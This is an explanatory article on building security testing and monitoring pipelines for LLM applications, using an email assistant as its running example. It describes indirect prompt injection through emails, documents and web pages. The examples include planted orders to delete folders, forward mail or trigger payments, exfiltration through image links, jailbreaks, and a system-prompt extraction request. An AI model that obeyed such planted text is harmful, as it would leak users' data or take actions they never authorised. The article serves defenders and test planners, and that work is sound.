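# In-house security audit pipelines for LLM systems: testing, monitoring and finding new threats

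## What an LLM security pipeline does and why ordinary testing is not enough

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. Developers train LLMs on enormous collections of writing, and the trained models can answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Companies now build them into customer-service tools, search systems and office software. An LLM application is software that sends users' requests and other text to a model and uses the output. An agent is an LLM application that chooses and carries out several steps with little human direction.

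An in-house security audit pipeline is an organisation's ongoing process for attacking its own LLM applications before outsiders do, monitoring them in use, investigating what goes wrong and checking that its defences work. Security teams have done most of this with ordinary software for decades, but some of the assumptions behind that practice don't hold for language models.

### One request through an email assistant

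Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read an employee's mailbox, search the company's internal documents and send mail. The company wrote the assistant but rents the model inside it from a developer. An employee asks the assistant to find a supplier's proposed delivery date, compare it with the contract and send a reply.

The assistant's software first combines the system prompt (the company's standing instructions), a description of the available tools and the employee's request into one block of text. The model processes the block and returns a tool call, which is a request for the software to do something, in this case to search the mailbox for the supplier's messages. The software runs the search, adds the messages to the block and sends it all back to the model. The model then asks for a document search, and the software adds the contract. On the third round, the model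 writes a reply and asks the software to send it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a request like this into eight stages, some of which can repeat. The model never accesses the mailbox directly, because every action goes through software that the company controls.

Outsiders can get their words into the block at several points. Anyone who knows the employee's address can put text in the mailbox, and so into the first search result. The document index may hold files that suppliers sent or pages that a colleague copied from the web. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) adds calendar invites to the list. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an email-search tool returns a message containing a claim that the previous search failed and a request to delete a project folder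 "to clear the cache". The employee's request may also contain a stranger's words if the employee pasted them in.

### The attacks, on this example

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who might tell the assistant to ignore its system prompt and print it out. In an indirect injection, the text is in material that the model reads, such as a supplier's email with a line in white type asking the assistant to forward every message about invoices to an outside address. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the person harmed by an indirect injection is often the user.

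A jailbreak is a prompt a user gives a model to make it produce output its developer has forbidden. For example, an employee might use role-play to make an assistant write malware. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, while NIST defines it as an attack by the system's own user on the restrictions around a model's output. When planning defences, who wrote the hostile text and who is harmed matter more than the label.

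Data leakage occurs when the assistant gives information to someone who has no right to it. The assistant may do this openly, by sending an email, or it may put the stolen text in the web address of an image, so that the text is sent out when a program loads the image. *EchoLeak* (2025) documents a data leakage vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial office assistant. An outsider could extract sensitive data from a user's session by sending the user an email, without the user clicking anything.

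A poisoned document is a file that an attacker plants in the index so that the assistant gives a false answer or obeys a hidden instruction whenever someone asks about a certain subject. NIST cites work in which a single crafted document caused several kinds of bad behaviour.

Excessive permissions are a design weakness that determines how much damage any of these attacks can do. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an assistant much like this one, but meant only to summarise mail. Its developers picked a tool that can also send mail, and a malicious email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. OWASP offers three fixes: a tool that can only read, a login with read-only rights, and a rule that the user must press "send" on every message. The company in the running example wants its assistant to send mail, which the first two fixes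 would prevent, so it can use only the third. It can also run document searches with the rights of the employee who asked, instead of using a master account that opens everyone's files. OWASP's 2026 ranking of LLM risks puts prompt injection first and excessive agency third, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026).

### Where ordinary tests fall short

A conventional software test specifies an input and the expected output. Developers rerun it after every change, and a failure means something broke. This works because the same program gives the same result for the same input.

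A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Most models have a setting, the temperature, that controls how much chance affects the choice of words, but setting it to zero does not remove all the variation. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) attributes the remaining differences to rounding in the hardware, details of the sampling code and the way providers process requests in batches. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that differences can persist when the model always picks the most likely next word.

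Suppose a hostile email gets the assistant to forward private messages in 5% of attempts, and that attempts are independent. A single test run will miss the weakness 95% of the time. Twenty runs will still miss it about a third of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and a tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An attacker who sends a hundred such emails has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

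Variation also changes what a failed test means. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on choosing which tests to rerun, takes up an argument by Ma and colleagues that one failed case does not show that a new version of an LLM application is worse than the old one. They argue that testers should compare results over "slices", groups of related cases on which the model performs similarly. A single failure still matters to security testers, even though it is weak evidence that the new version is worse, because one forwarded mailbox proves that the assistant can leak data.

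A deeper problem is that instructions and data reach the model in the same block of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data so that the database engine never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts what comes next from a single sequence of text, whether a given sentence came from the company or from a stranger. Filters that block known phrases do little good, because an attacker can keep rewording the same instruction.

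So testers cannot confirm that they have fixed a prompt injection the way they could confirm a fix in database code. If the assistant resists 500 hostile emails, the company knows only that it resisted those 500. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate the weaknesses that attackers with more time, more resources or better luck could exploit.

David C hedges the claim that prompt injection has no cure, saying there is "a good chance" that it will never be mitigated as thoroughly as SQL injection. He reasons from how current models work and offers no proof about future ones. Zhang and colleagues go further and call some failures of language models theoretically unavoidable, though they do so in a position paper written to argue for monitoring. Developers do train models to ignore instructions inside data. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating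 indirect prompt injections*, reports that such training lowered the success rate of attacks on Google's Gemini model, but gives no figures and says that prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from. A company deploying an assistant now should plan for some attacks to succeed.

The company could instead try to remove the danger by design. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is good advice, but following it here would make that morning's request fail, because once the supplier's message is in the block, the assistant could no longer open the contract or send mail in the employee's name. A company that wants the feature has to accept part of the risk and monitor it. David C suggests that if the company cannot tolerate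 the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

Finally, test results go out of date. The assistant's behaviour depends on the model, the system prompt, the documents and the tools, and any of these can change while the company's own code stays the same. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* notes that providers update their models, sometimes without a new version number. OWASP gives the example of a tool that developers tried out and dropped but that is still available to the agent. The mailbox changes with every message. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) holds that without a standard set of regression tests (old cases that a team reruns after each change), teams often notice a decline only weeks or months after deployment.

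Ordinary testing still works for the parts of the assistant that are ordinary software. If the code behind the "send" tool refuses any outside address that the employee has not confirmed, a conventional test can check this and will give the same result each time. This is one reason to put the important limits in code, where the model's output cannot override them. Guidance on testing the other parts is newer and more limited. *Testing the Untestable?* (2025) observes that many studies look at how language models can help test software, but relatively few look at how to test software that contains a language model.

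### The pipeline as a loop

No round of testing can show for certain that an LLM system is secure, so the work has to be repeated. Companies divide it differently, and in a small company one person may do several of these jobs, but the usual steps and owners are as follows.

1. List the systems. The product team records each LLM application, with its model and version, system prompt, tools, permissions, data sources and a named owner. The security team keeps the list complete. The entry for the email assistant notes that it can send mail in an employee's name.

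2. Model the threats. Product and security staff work out who could get text in front of the model, what that person might want, and the worst that the tools would allow. David C gives a blunt measure for the last of these: assume that the attacker has direct access to the tools. OWASP, announcing its guide to red teaming (attacking one's own system to find weaknesses), wants data scientists, ethicists and lawyers involved as well.

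3. Test before release. A red team, in-house or hired, attacks the assistant by hand and with software, while the product team reruns the old cases. They need to test the whole application, including retrieval and tool use, as *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) argues; a score for the model alone is not enough. Here that means planting a hostile email in a test mailbox and seeing whether a message goes out.

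4. Record and monitor. The product team builds the logging and the security team watches it. Failed tool calls deserve attention, in David C's view, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right and the failures come first.

5. Investigate and respond. The security team traces the bad action back to the text that caused it, and the product team limits the damage, perhaps by switching off the "send" tool for a day. Legal staff decide whom the company must inform.

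6. Add the finding to the tests. The red team or security team reproduces the attack, writes variants of it and gives it an owner, who is responsible for the repair. Gavish describes a routine of this kind at Google, where staff also check each new attack for duplicates and classify it by technique and impact.

7. Audit the whole. Internal auditors, who neither built nor run the controls, check that the earlier steps took place and that they work. They might pick one past incident and ask to see the log, the repair and the test that came out of it.

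The sixth step sends the team back to earlier steps. Suppose an instruction in a PDF attachment gets past the assistant's defences. The team adds the attachment to the test set and returns to the second step, because nobody had counted attachments as a way in. A change inside the company, such as a new model version or a new tool, should restart the work from the third step, even if no one has attacked the assistant.

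### Model developers and application owners

The company in the example is an application owner. It builds on a model that someone else trained, and it can see and change different things than the model's developer can.

| | Model developer | Application owner |
|---|---|---|
| Training and internal parameters | Controls both | Usually has no access |
| System prompt, tools, permissions | Sets none of them for the customer's application | Can change them at any time |
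| Emails and documents | Receives only what the application sends | Can trace a hostile text to its sender or file |
| Model updates | Chooses the date and content | May get no notice |
| Attacks on other companies | May see patterns across customers, where contracts allow | Sees its own traffic only |

The application owner and the model's developer are responsible for different defenses. OWASP says that safeguards in the system prompt and input handling can reduce prompt injection, but that effective prevention of jailbreaks needs continuing updates to the model's training, which only the developer can supply. An application owner who finds a new jailbreak can report it and restrict what the assistant does in the meantime. The owner alone is responsible for excessive permissions, because training the model can't restrict a login that opens every employee's files. NIST recommends that designers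 treat the model as an untrusted component and design the application to limit the harm from bad output.

Some organisations fall between the two. Google trains Gemini and also builds it into Gmail, so a defence that Gavish describes may depend on retraining the model, which the company that rents its model cannot copy. A company that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, decides for itself when to update and can train the model further. It is also responsible for checking where the model came from. NIST cites research in which backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger phrase) survived later training by the people who had downloaded the model.

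## What published guidance recommends and how many organisations follow it

An organisation can start building this loop from public documents. OWASP has written detailed instructions for attacking LLM applications, but it gives testers very little guidance on how many times to try an attack or what result to accept. NIST is adapting its general cybersecurity guidance to AI. Its documents on securing LLM assistants and agents were still drafts or plans in autumn 2026.

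### OWASP's testing guides

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides red teaming into four phases. In model evaluation, testers attack the model by itself to look for jailbreaks, leaked training data and toxic output, and they check where the model came from. Implementation testing covers the system prompt, filters and document index that developers put around the model. System evaluation covers the ordinary software, such as tools, logins and third-party packages, and how the model's output can affect it. Runtime analysis covers the application in use, including staff who trust it too much and business processes that break when the application is wrong.

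The company with the email assistant rents its model, so it can do only part of the first phase, and most of its work falls in the other three.

Testing at more than one level helps a team decide where to make a fix. In one attack, for example, the model puts stolen text in the web address of an image, and the text leaves the company when a program loads that image. Testing the model alone can show that it will write such a link, but only testing the whole application shows whether any program loads the image. OWASP recommends defending at both points by limiting the model's output and sanitising web addresses in code.

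Each phase in OWASP's guide has a checklist with dozens of items, many of them only a few words long. The implementation testing checklist includes "thermal/mechanical prompt attacks" without explaining the term. OWASP describes the guide as an introductory primer and lists techniques rather than giving full procedures. A team can use the checklists to spot what it has forgotten, but will have to learn elsewhere how to run most of the tests.

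The OWASP guide is stronger on the link between testing and monitoring. OWASP wants the red team to check the monitoring, although building it is not the team's job. If testers inject hostile prompts for an afternoon and the security team receives no alert, the testers should report that as a finding. OWASP also recommends keeping an unalterable log of every prompt at each stage, before and after the software adds retrieved documents. It recommends regular incident rehearsals and a chart showing who does what during an incident.

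OWASP lists free tools that send large numbers of attack prompts to a model, including Promptfoo, Microsoft's PyRIT and Nvidia's garak. It warns that a model that passes most of a tool's tests may still fail others, and that a failure may only mean the test suited a different model. The tools also differ in how well they judge whether an attack worked, so somebody has to read the results.

A longer document, the GenAI Red Teaming Manual, followed in 2026 and is listed as version 1.0 on OWASP's *Whitepapers/Guides* page. Unlike the earlier guide, which goes layer by layer, the manual follows one attack exercise from start to finish in eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It was open for public comment in July, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to it.

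NeuralTrust describes some of what the manual adds. In the persistence phase, testers check whether an attack can outlast one chat session by corrupting an agent's memory or tools. At the end, they pair each confirmed attack with a way to detect it and add the attack to the regression tests. The manual's metrics include attack success rate, false-positive rate and pass@k, which is usually the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass@k measures the danger from a patient attacker better than the success rate of a single try. NeuralTrust has an interest in promoting the manual because it sells AI security products and the appendix features one of NeuralTrust's own jailbreak techniques.

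OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of its online AI Exchange, is the most practical of its documents for a team about to run its first test. It describes a nine-step procedure for testing for prompt injection. Testers collect known attacks, adapt them to the application, and pair each one with an automatic check for success. They plant some attacks in the material the application reads, and add variations such as synonyms and unusual encodings. They then run everything several times with the same model version, tools and permissions as the live system. The last three steps are to judge the harm, decide whether the company can accept it, and repeat the exercise regularly.

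How well a test works depends heavily on its automatic check. In one of OWASP's examples, a support ticket contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to fetch the main database password and put it in the answer. The check looks for a call to the password tool followed by any action that sends data outside. This is better than searching the reply for a password because it also catches leaks through other channels. Another example uses a request for a colleague's phone number and counts any series of digits as a leak. An order number would also trigger that check, so a real test would need a narrower one.

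OWASP also tells agent testers to decide in advance which layers they will cover and how deeply, and to report every threat category they left out, since "coverage gaps are findings." Without this rule, a team that never tested document retrieval could submit the same clean report as one that tested it thoroughly and found nothing.

### Lists of systems, components and attacks

This testing depends on the company knowing which AI systems it uses. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* page advises organisations to begin by finding every AI system in operation, rating its risk by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its possible impact, and giving it an owner. The 2025 guide adds that without an agreed policy, staff are likely to use unapproved AI tools, and the inventory should include them.

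Who can send text to the model is a better basis for prioritising applications than whether they are internal or public. OWASP's guide suggests that internal applications might be less risky than public-facing ones. This would mislead the company in the example, because anyone can send text to its email assistant even though only employees can open it.

An inventory lists applications, and a component list records the parts inside each one. OWASP recommends a machine learning bill of materials for any custom model, and points to the CycloneDX format for writing it. This document records the models and related parts in a system. The email assistant has no custom model, but its owner would benefit from a similar list of the rented model and its version, the software that opens PDF attachments, the model that makes documents searchable, and the packages each tool uses. When someone reports a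 flaw in the PDF software, the security team can look up which applications use it. The list will have gaps, because the developer of a rented model may not disclose what went into it.

Teams also need common names for attacks so that they don't count the same one twice. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), which classifies attacks on AI systems by technique. According to NeuralTrust, OWASP's manual links its methods to ATLAS and to OWASP's own lists, so that a company can trace each test to a known threat. Such a catalogue can't show how likely a particular company is to face a given attack, and it will always lag behind new attacks.

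*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, is a shorter list that suits the email assistant. Its ten categories are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. It gives real cases for several of these, including EchoLeak for goal hijacking.

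The threat model for the email assistant would start with goal hijacking, tool misuse and privileges, because the assistant reads strangers' messages and can send mail in an employee's name. Human trust also belongs near the top, because the main safeguard is an employee who checks each message before sending it. The team can leave out messages between agents, as there is only one agent. Memory poisoning matters only if the assistant keeps notes between sessions. The team should record why it dropped a category, because a new feature could make that category relevant again.

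### NIST's drafts and plans

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft consists mainly of tables that give AI-specific considerations and a proposed priority from 1 to 3 for each part of the framework. The profile could help a security manager organise AI security work within an existing programme, but a tester would still need a procedure such as OWASP's.

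The draft came out in December 2025, and NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026. It held working sessions in April and May, and the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, later listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", so the same document may appear under two names.

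A second project, NIST's control overlays for AI systems, should eventually be more specific. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of security controls that NIST derives by adjusting a general baseline. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page lists five planned uses: LLM assistants, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers. The email assistant would fall under both LLM assistants and single agents.

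NIST began with the overlay for predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast. In late October 2026, the newest draft text on the project's page was an annotated outline of that overlay, which NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. NIST had hoped to release a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. The overlays will be optional, and organisations may adopt only the suggestions they want.

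Guidance on logging and incident response is at an earlier stage, and NIST has yet to advise companies on what to log for an agent. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its incident-response guide, SP 800-61, and is considering changes to its log-management guide, SP 800-92. The plans came out of a workshop with more than 400 participants, some of whom warned that automated attacks and agent failures may move faster than human responders. NIST concluded that incident procedures written for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

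NIST completed its Generative AI Profile before OWASP wrote its 2025 guide. The guide recommends the profile for deciding the scope of a red-teaming exercise and quotes its advice on who should take part. NIST says that the quality of the results depends on the testers' background and expertise, and that a team from several disciplines can find flaws in the different settings where people will use the system.

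The table sets out what each document contributes to the main parts of a pipeline.

| Pipeline element | OWASP guide (2025) | OWASP AI Exchange chapter | OWASP manual (2026), per NeuralTrust | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and component list | Inventory of LLM use; bill of materials for custom models | List of agents, tools and data sources | Map of entry points and data flows | "Identify" function in the draft profile |
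| Threat model | Questions about what could go wrong | Every outside input and trust boundary | Known threats laid over the map | "Identify" function in the draft profile |
| Pre-release tests | Checklists for four phases | Procedures for prompt injection, agents and retrieval | Exploitation, persistence and impact phases | Overlays for assistants and agents, planned |
| Logging and monitoring | Unalterable logs; alerts that the red team tries out | Checks that an agent cannot alter its logs | A means of detection for each confirmed attack | Changes to log guidance under study |
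| Response | Rehearsals and named roles | Response time counts towards the test result | Repairs and regression tests | Revised incident guide, planned |

OWASP's documents agree that testers should draw up a threat model first, attack the whole application as well as the model, repeat each attack because the output varies, and retest after a fix. Testers should also run conventional security tests, not just LLM-specific ones. OWASP adds in its 2025 guide that red teaming has limited value in an organisation that has not yet learned to write secure software.

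### The tests for the email assistant

The AI Exchange chapter is detailed enough to turn into a test plan. Applying OWASP's procedures for prompt injection, agents and retrieval to the email assistant would produce roughly the following tests.

1. Normal use. The tester confirms that the "send" button and the access rules work on ordinary requests. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked.

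2. Direct injection. The tester, acting as an employee, tells the assistant to print its system prompt. An automatic check searches the answer for a distinctive phrase from that prompt.

3. A hostile email. The tester sends a message with hidden instructions from an outside address to a test mailbox, then asks the assistant an everyday question about that supplier. The check looks for an attempt to send mail to an address that the request did not call for.

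4. Other ways in. The tester repeats the attack through attachments, calendar invites, documents and error messages from tools.

5. Long conversations. The tester spreads the attack over ten or more turns. OWASP wants separate results for single messages and long exchanges, since an assistant that resists the first message may give way later.

6. Direct calls to the tools. The tester bypasses the model and sends forged "send" and "search" commands to the software behind it. If the only rule against outside addresses is a sentence in the system prompt, the forged command will go through.

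7. Access to documents. Using a junior employee's login, the tester queries the index directly for files that only directors may read. The application fails if the index returns one, even if the model would have declined to use it.

8. Planted documents. The tester uploads a poisoned file by the route that a supplier would use, and checks whether the search finds it before checking whether the model obeys it. Some of these files should be only loosely related to the question, because search software sometimes returns unexpected passages.

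9. Deleted documents. The tester deletes a contract, or restricts access to it, and checks that the index and any stored search results reflect the change.

10. Links and images. The tester looks at what the mail program does with web addresses, images and formatting in the assistant's replies.

11. The employee's approval. The tester gives staff a long run of harmless messages to approve, followed by a harmful one, and tries urgent wording as well. This shows whether the "send" button is still a safeguard at the end of a busy day.

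12. The logs. During an attack, the tester checks whether the assistant can suppress or change the record of its own actions.

13. Harmless messages. The tester runs ordinary mail through the same defences and counts how much they block. A newsletter about prompt injection would be a good case to include, since it may quote the very phrases that a filter looks for.

Tests 6, 7 and 9 are mostly conventional, and a developer can automate them with a clear pass or fail result. Testers need to repeat the tests that depend on the model's behaviour, and OWASP asks them to report how often each attack worked. Test 11 needs volunteers and some care, because it involves deceiving staff.

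Suppose the hostile email in test 3 works in 3 of 60 attempts. Under OWASP's rule, the application fails if the company can't accept the harm, given how likely someone is to try the attack. Testers should assume that attackers already know the technique, and for indirect injection the likelihood depends on how easily an attacker can get the text into what the application reads. Anyone can send an email, so here it is high. OWASP allows a company to pass an application despite a successful attack if an alert would bring a response in time. But nobody can recall a message once it has reached an outside address, so the email assistant fails unless the alert holds the message back.

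### The missing numbers

OWASP doesn't explain where the 60 attempts in that example should come from. The AI Exchange chapter tells testers to run the test "multiple times". In an illustration in the 2025 guide, a prompt that succeeds after 15 attempts is flagged as a potential vulnerability. OWASP promises guidance on thresholds in a later version.

Fifteen attempts would be too few for the email assistant, because they would have only a 54% chance of exposing the hostile email that works 5% of the time. The number a team needs depends on the rarest failure it wants to catch. If attempts are independent, a team needs *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) attempts, rounded up, to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once, where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt.

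| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 18.1% | 15 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures apply to one fixed attack. A team that runs the same email 299 times learns a lot about that email but nothing about a differently worded one, so it has to divide its test runs between repeating attacks and varying them. A sensible approach is to try many attacks a few times each, then repeat the ones that came close to succeeding.

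The guidance also leaves the frequency of testing largely open. OWASP's 2025 guide recommends assessing an application "ideally weekly or even more often", while the AI Exchange chapter recommends testing regularly and at least before deployment. Weekly testing can be expensive. Trying each of 200 attacks 59 times takes 11,800 runs, and at three model calls per run the company would pay for about 35,000 calls a week. Most teams would do better to run a small set of old attacks every week and the full set after each change to the model, prompt or tools.

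The guidance also gives no threshold for deciding that a system's security has got worse. If the hostile email works in 3 of 60 attempts this month and 6 of 60 next month, the observed rate has doubled, but chance could easily explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the first result alone runs from about 2% to 14%. OWASP acknowledges that an attack's effects are hard to tell from normal variation, and leaves the organisation's security, legal and risk staff to agree on thresholds among themselves.

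There is a good argument for leaving numbers out of the guidance. A chatbot that quotes a wrong price and an assistant that forwards a mailbox do different amounts of harm, so a single pass mark would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Teams might also treat a published number as a target and stop at the minimum. But without numbers, one company can try each attack twice and another 300 times, and both can truthfully claim to follow OWASP's guidance. A company that uses these documents should write its own numbers into the test plan before the first run, so that nobody chooses them to defend a result.

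### Who follows the guidance

It is much easier to find out what the guidance recommends than how many organisations follow it. Anyone can copy OWASP's 2025 guide under an open licence and read it without recording whether they ran any of the tests. When OWASP (2026) announced its new Top 10 for LLM applications, it said its AI security community had over 30,000 members. That shows wide interest, but people can join without their employers changing anything.

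Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who lead OWASP's work on agents, name some of its adopters. Microsoft and Nvidia cite the work in their own guidance, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft refer to its threat list or build it into products, and GoDaddy has put one of its proposals, a naming service for agents, into production. These are all large technology companies, and a company can cite a threat list without running the tests.

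The 2025 guide describes red teaming at five "influential" organisations without naming them. One has had a formal process since 2018 and uses automation to try thousands of prompts quickly; another relies partly on a network of outside experts. The guide gives no figures for attacks before and after red teaming, and these organisations are not representative of ordinary companies with small security teams. Mondaq's article on the NIST draft claims that many organisations lack dedicated resources to manage AI risks fully, which is plausible, but it gives no figure.

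Some companies test because a supplier requires it. For example, OWASP reports that start-ups must carry out red teaming under Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment. Such requirements probably get more companies to test than voluntary guidance does, but they may also encourage companies to do the minimum.

None of this shows what share of organisations follow the guidance, and a survey would need narrow questions to measure it. If a survey asks whether a company assesses the security of its AI tools, a security chief can answer yes because the company sent a vendor a questionnaire. Researchers would learn more by asking how many LLM applications the company has, when it last planted a hostile document in one of them, how many times it repeated the attack, and whether an alert went off. Respondents could still describe only the applications they know about, and few will volunteer that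 they skipped the tests. Surveys by companies that sell testing tools need extra caution, because those companies benefit from results that show a large gap between guidance and practice.

The agreement between the documents is also weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them share contributors and sources. OWASP's 2025 guide draws on NIST, and the expert board that reviewed OWASP's list for agents included Apostol Vassilev of NIST and staff from Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon Web Services. Security vendors contribute to OWASP's documents and sponsor the project, although OWASP says that sponsors get no special say in how it is run. Still, experienced people have converged on this advice, and much of it follows from how the systems work. For example, an index that returns directors' files to a junior employee is faulty regardless of the survey data.

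Neither expert agreement nor self-report can show whether companies that follow the guidance suffer fewer incidents. Comparing them with companies that don't follow it could overstate the benefit, because the ones that follow it may have better security to begin with, or understate it, because they also keep better logs and so notice attacks that others miss. A large company could get a fairer answer by introducing the full set of tests to its applications in random order and, partway through, having an outside team attack the applications with and without the tests, using methods not used in earlier tests of either group.

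## What to record, and how records reveal an attack

OWASP advises companies to log every prompt, and NIST has yet to say what they should log for an agent. To fully explain why the email assistant sent a message to a stranger, an investigator would need to know, besides the prompts, where each text came from, what tool calls the model made, and who approved the result. A position paper by Zhang and colleagues lists the records that could expose each of fourteen kinds of threat to LLM applications.

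### The case for monitoring after release

Zhang and colleagues argue that a company should treat successful attacks as a normal part of running an LLM application and prepare to notice them. They start from an old principle of software engineering, that no program of any size is free of defects. Developers can sometimes prove mathematically that a component of ordinary software meets its specification, but Zhang and colleagues hold that the randomness of language models rules out comparable guarantees.

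IT departments already monitor office computers through endpoint detection and response, in which software on each machine reports the machine's activity and a team investigates anything odd. Zhang and colleagues want an equivalent for LLM applications. One difficulty is that a hijacked email assistant leaves records of a successful mailbox search and a sent message, which look like its daily work. Ordinary software usually fails visibly, with a crash or an error code.

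The paper also argues that red teaming, guardrails and safety training are useful but not enough without monitoring. Red teams work at intervals and try only the attacks they can think of. Guardrails (filters and rules that check one input, output or action at a time) can miss an attack spread over several steps. Safety training will never work perfectly.

Their objection to red teaming partly applies to their own proposal, because someone also has to think of the patterns a monitor looks for. But records, unlike tests, can reveal past attacks that nobody knew to look for at the time. If researchers publish a new attack in June, a company that has kept its records can search them back to January for signs of it. An alert may still come after the email has gone, so the argument supports monitoring only as an addition to limits in code.

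Zhang and colleagues ran no experiments, so they don't measure what share of attacks their records would expose or how many false alarms they would raise. They offer thresholds, such as 100,000 tokens (word fragments) for one request, only as examples. They also don't cover ordinary software flaws or attacks during a model's training. The company still needs its usual logs of logins, servers and network traffic, because the use of a stolen administrator's password would show up there.

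### Eight stages and fourteen threats

Applied to the email assistant, the paper's eight stages are roughly these.

1. The employee types a request.
2. The assistant's software checks which tools are available.
3. The software combines the request with the system prompt and tool descriptions and sends the block to the model. The paper gives the label 3* to any search of a document index or long-term memory at this point.
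4. The model returns an intermediate answer or names the tools it wants to use.
5. The software runs the tools and collects the results.
6. The software assembles the final prompt.
7. The model writes its final response.
8. The software delivers the response to the employee.

Stages 3 to 5 can repeat, as when the assistant searches the mailbox and then looks for the contract. The list helps a company decide where to record, because strangers' text enters mainly at stages 3* and 5, and a message leaves the company at stage 5. A company that keeps only the chat transcript records stages 1 and 8, so it misses both the hostile email and the tool call.

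The fourteen threats come from a technical reference being prepared in Singapore. Several records involve a hash, a short code that software computes from a text or file. The same input always gives the same hash, and any change almost certainly gives a different one.

| Threat | What happens | A record that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Outside text overrides the application's instructions | Source, content and position of each text in the prompt |
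| Adversarial inputs | An attacker disguises text to get past filters | Number of invisible characters; text inside images |
| Response manipulation | An attacker steers the model gradually, over many turns or through its memory | Safety score for each turn; changes to memory |
| Denial of service and unbounded loops | Requests use up computing power or money | Tool calls and tokens per request |
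| Live data poisoning | An attacker plants documents or fake feedback | Origin of each new document; changes to the index |
| Live model poisoning | An attacker alters the model after deployment | Hash of the model file, to check against a trusted value |
| Sensitive data leakage | The application reveals private data | User, query, document and access decision |
| Cross-context disclosure | One user's data reaches another user | Owner of each stored result, and who reused it |
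| Memorisation leakage | An attacker extracts training data by repeated questioning | Runs of nearly identical prompts |
| Model theft | An attacker copies the model through its answers or takes its files | Query volume; downloads of model files |
| Watermark removal | Someone strips the marks that identify AI output | Watermark score before and after processing |
| Model drift | Behaviour shifts with the inputs, index, settings or supplier's model | Versions and dates of each |
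| Misinformation | The application gives false or outdated answers | Sources for factual claims; age of documents |
| Application misuse | A user turns the application to forbidden ends | Variants of a refused request; unusual tool arguments |

The company with the email assistant can't collect all of this. Most records on model poisoning and theft belong to the developer who runs the model, as do some in other categories, such as readings of the model's internal state during a long conversation. Zhang and colleagues ask cloud providers to offer customers a limited, standard view of what happens inside. Until they do, the company can record everything its own software sends and receives, which covers most of what it needs to investigate an injection attack.

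### Injection through a retrieved document

In one of the paper's examples, an agent summarises a web page of product reviews. An attacker has hidden a line on the page claiming that the user has authorised a tip for the page's creator and telling the agent to call the payment tool.

The recommended practice is to log the identifier, search rank, hash, source, author and date of every retrieved passage, and to check the text itself. Several patterns may indicate an attack. The same document may keep turning up in requests that ended badly, or a document's hash may change when nobody in the company has edited it. A file may rank near the top in searches on unrelated subjects, which suggests that someone wrote it to match as many queries as possible. The text may also contain commands, or markers that imitate the end of the quoted material so that the model treats what follows as instructions.

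Commands in a mailbox are a weak sign of an attack. Zhang and colleagues assume that tools return structured data, so an order such as "delete the folder" stands out. That is reasonable for a weather service, but business emails are full of orders, such as a supplier's "please send the signed contract by Friday". Zhang and colleagues concede elsewhere that complex but legitimate instructions can look just like malicious ones.

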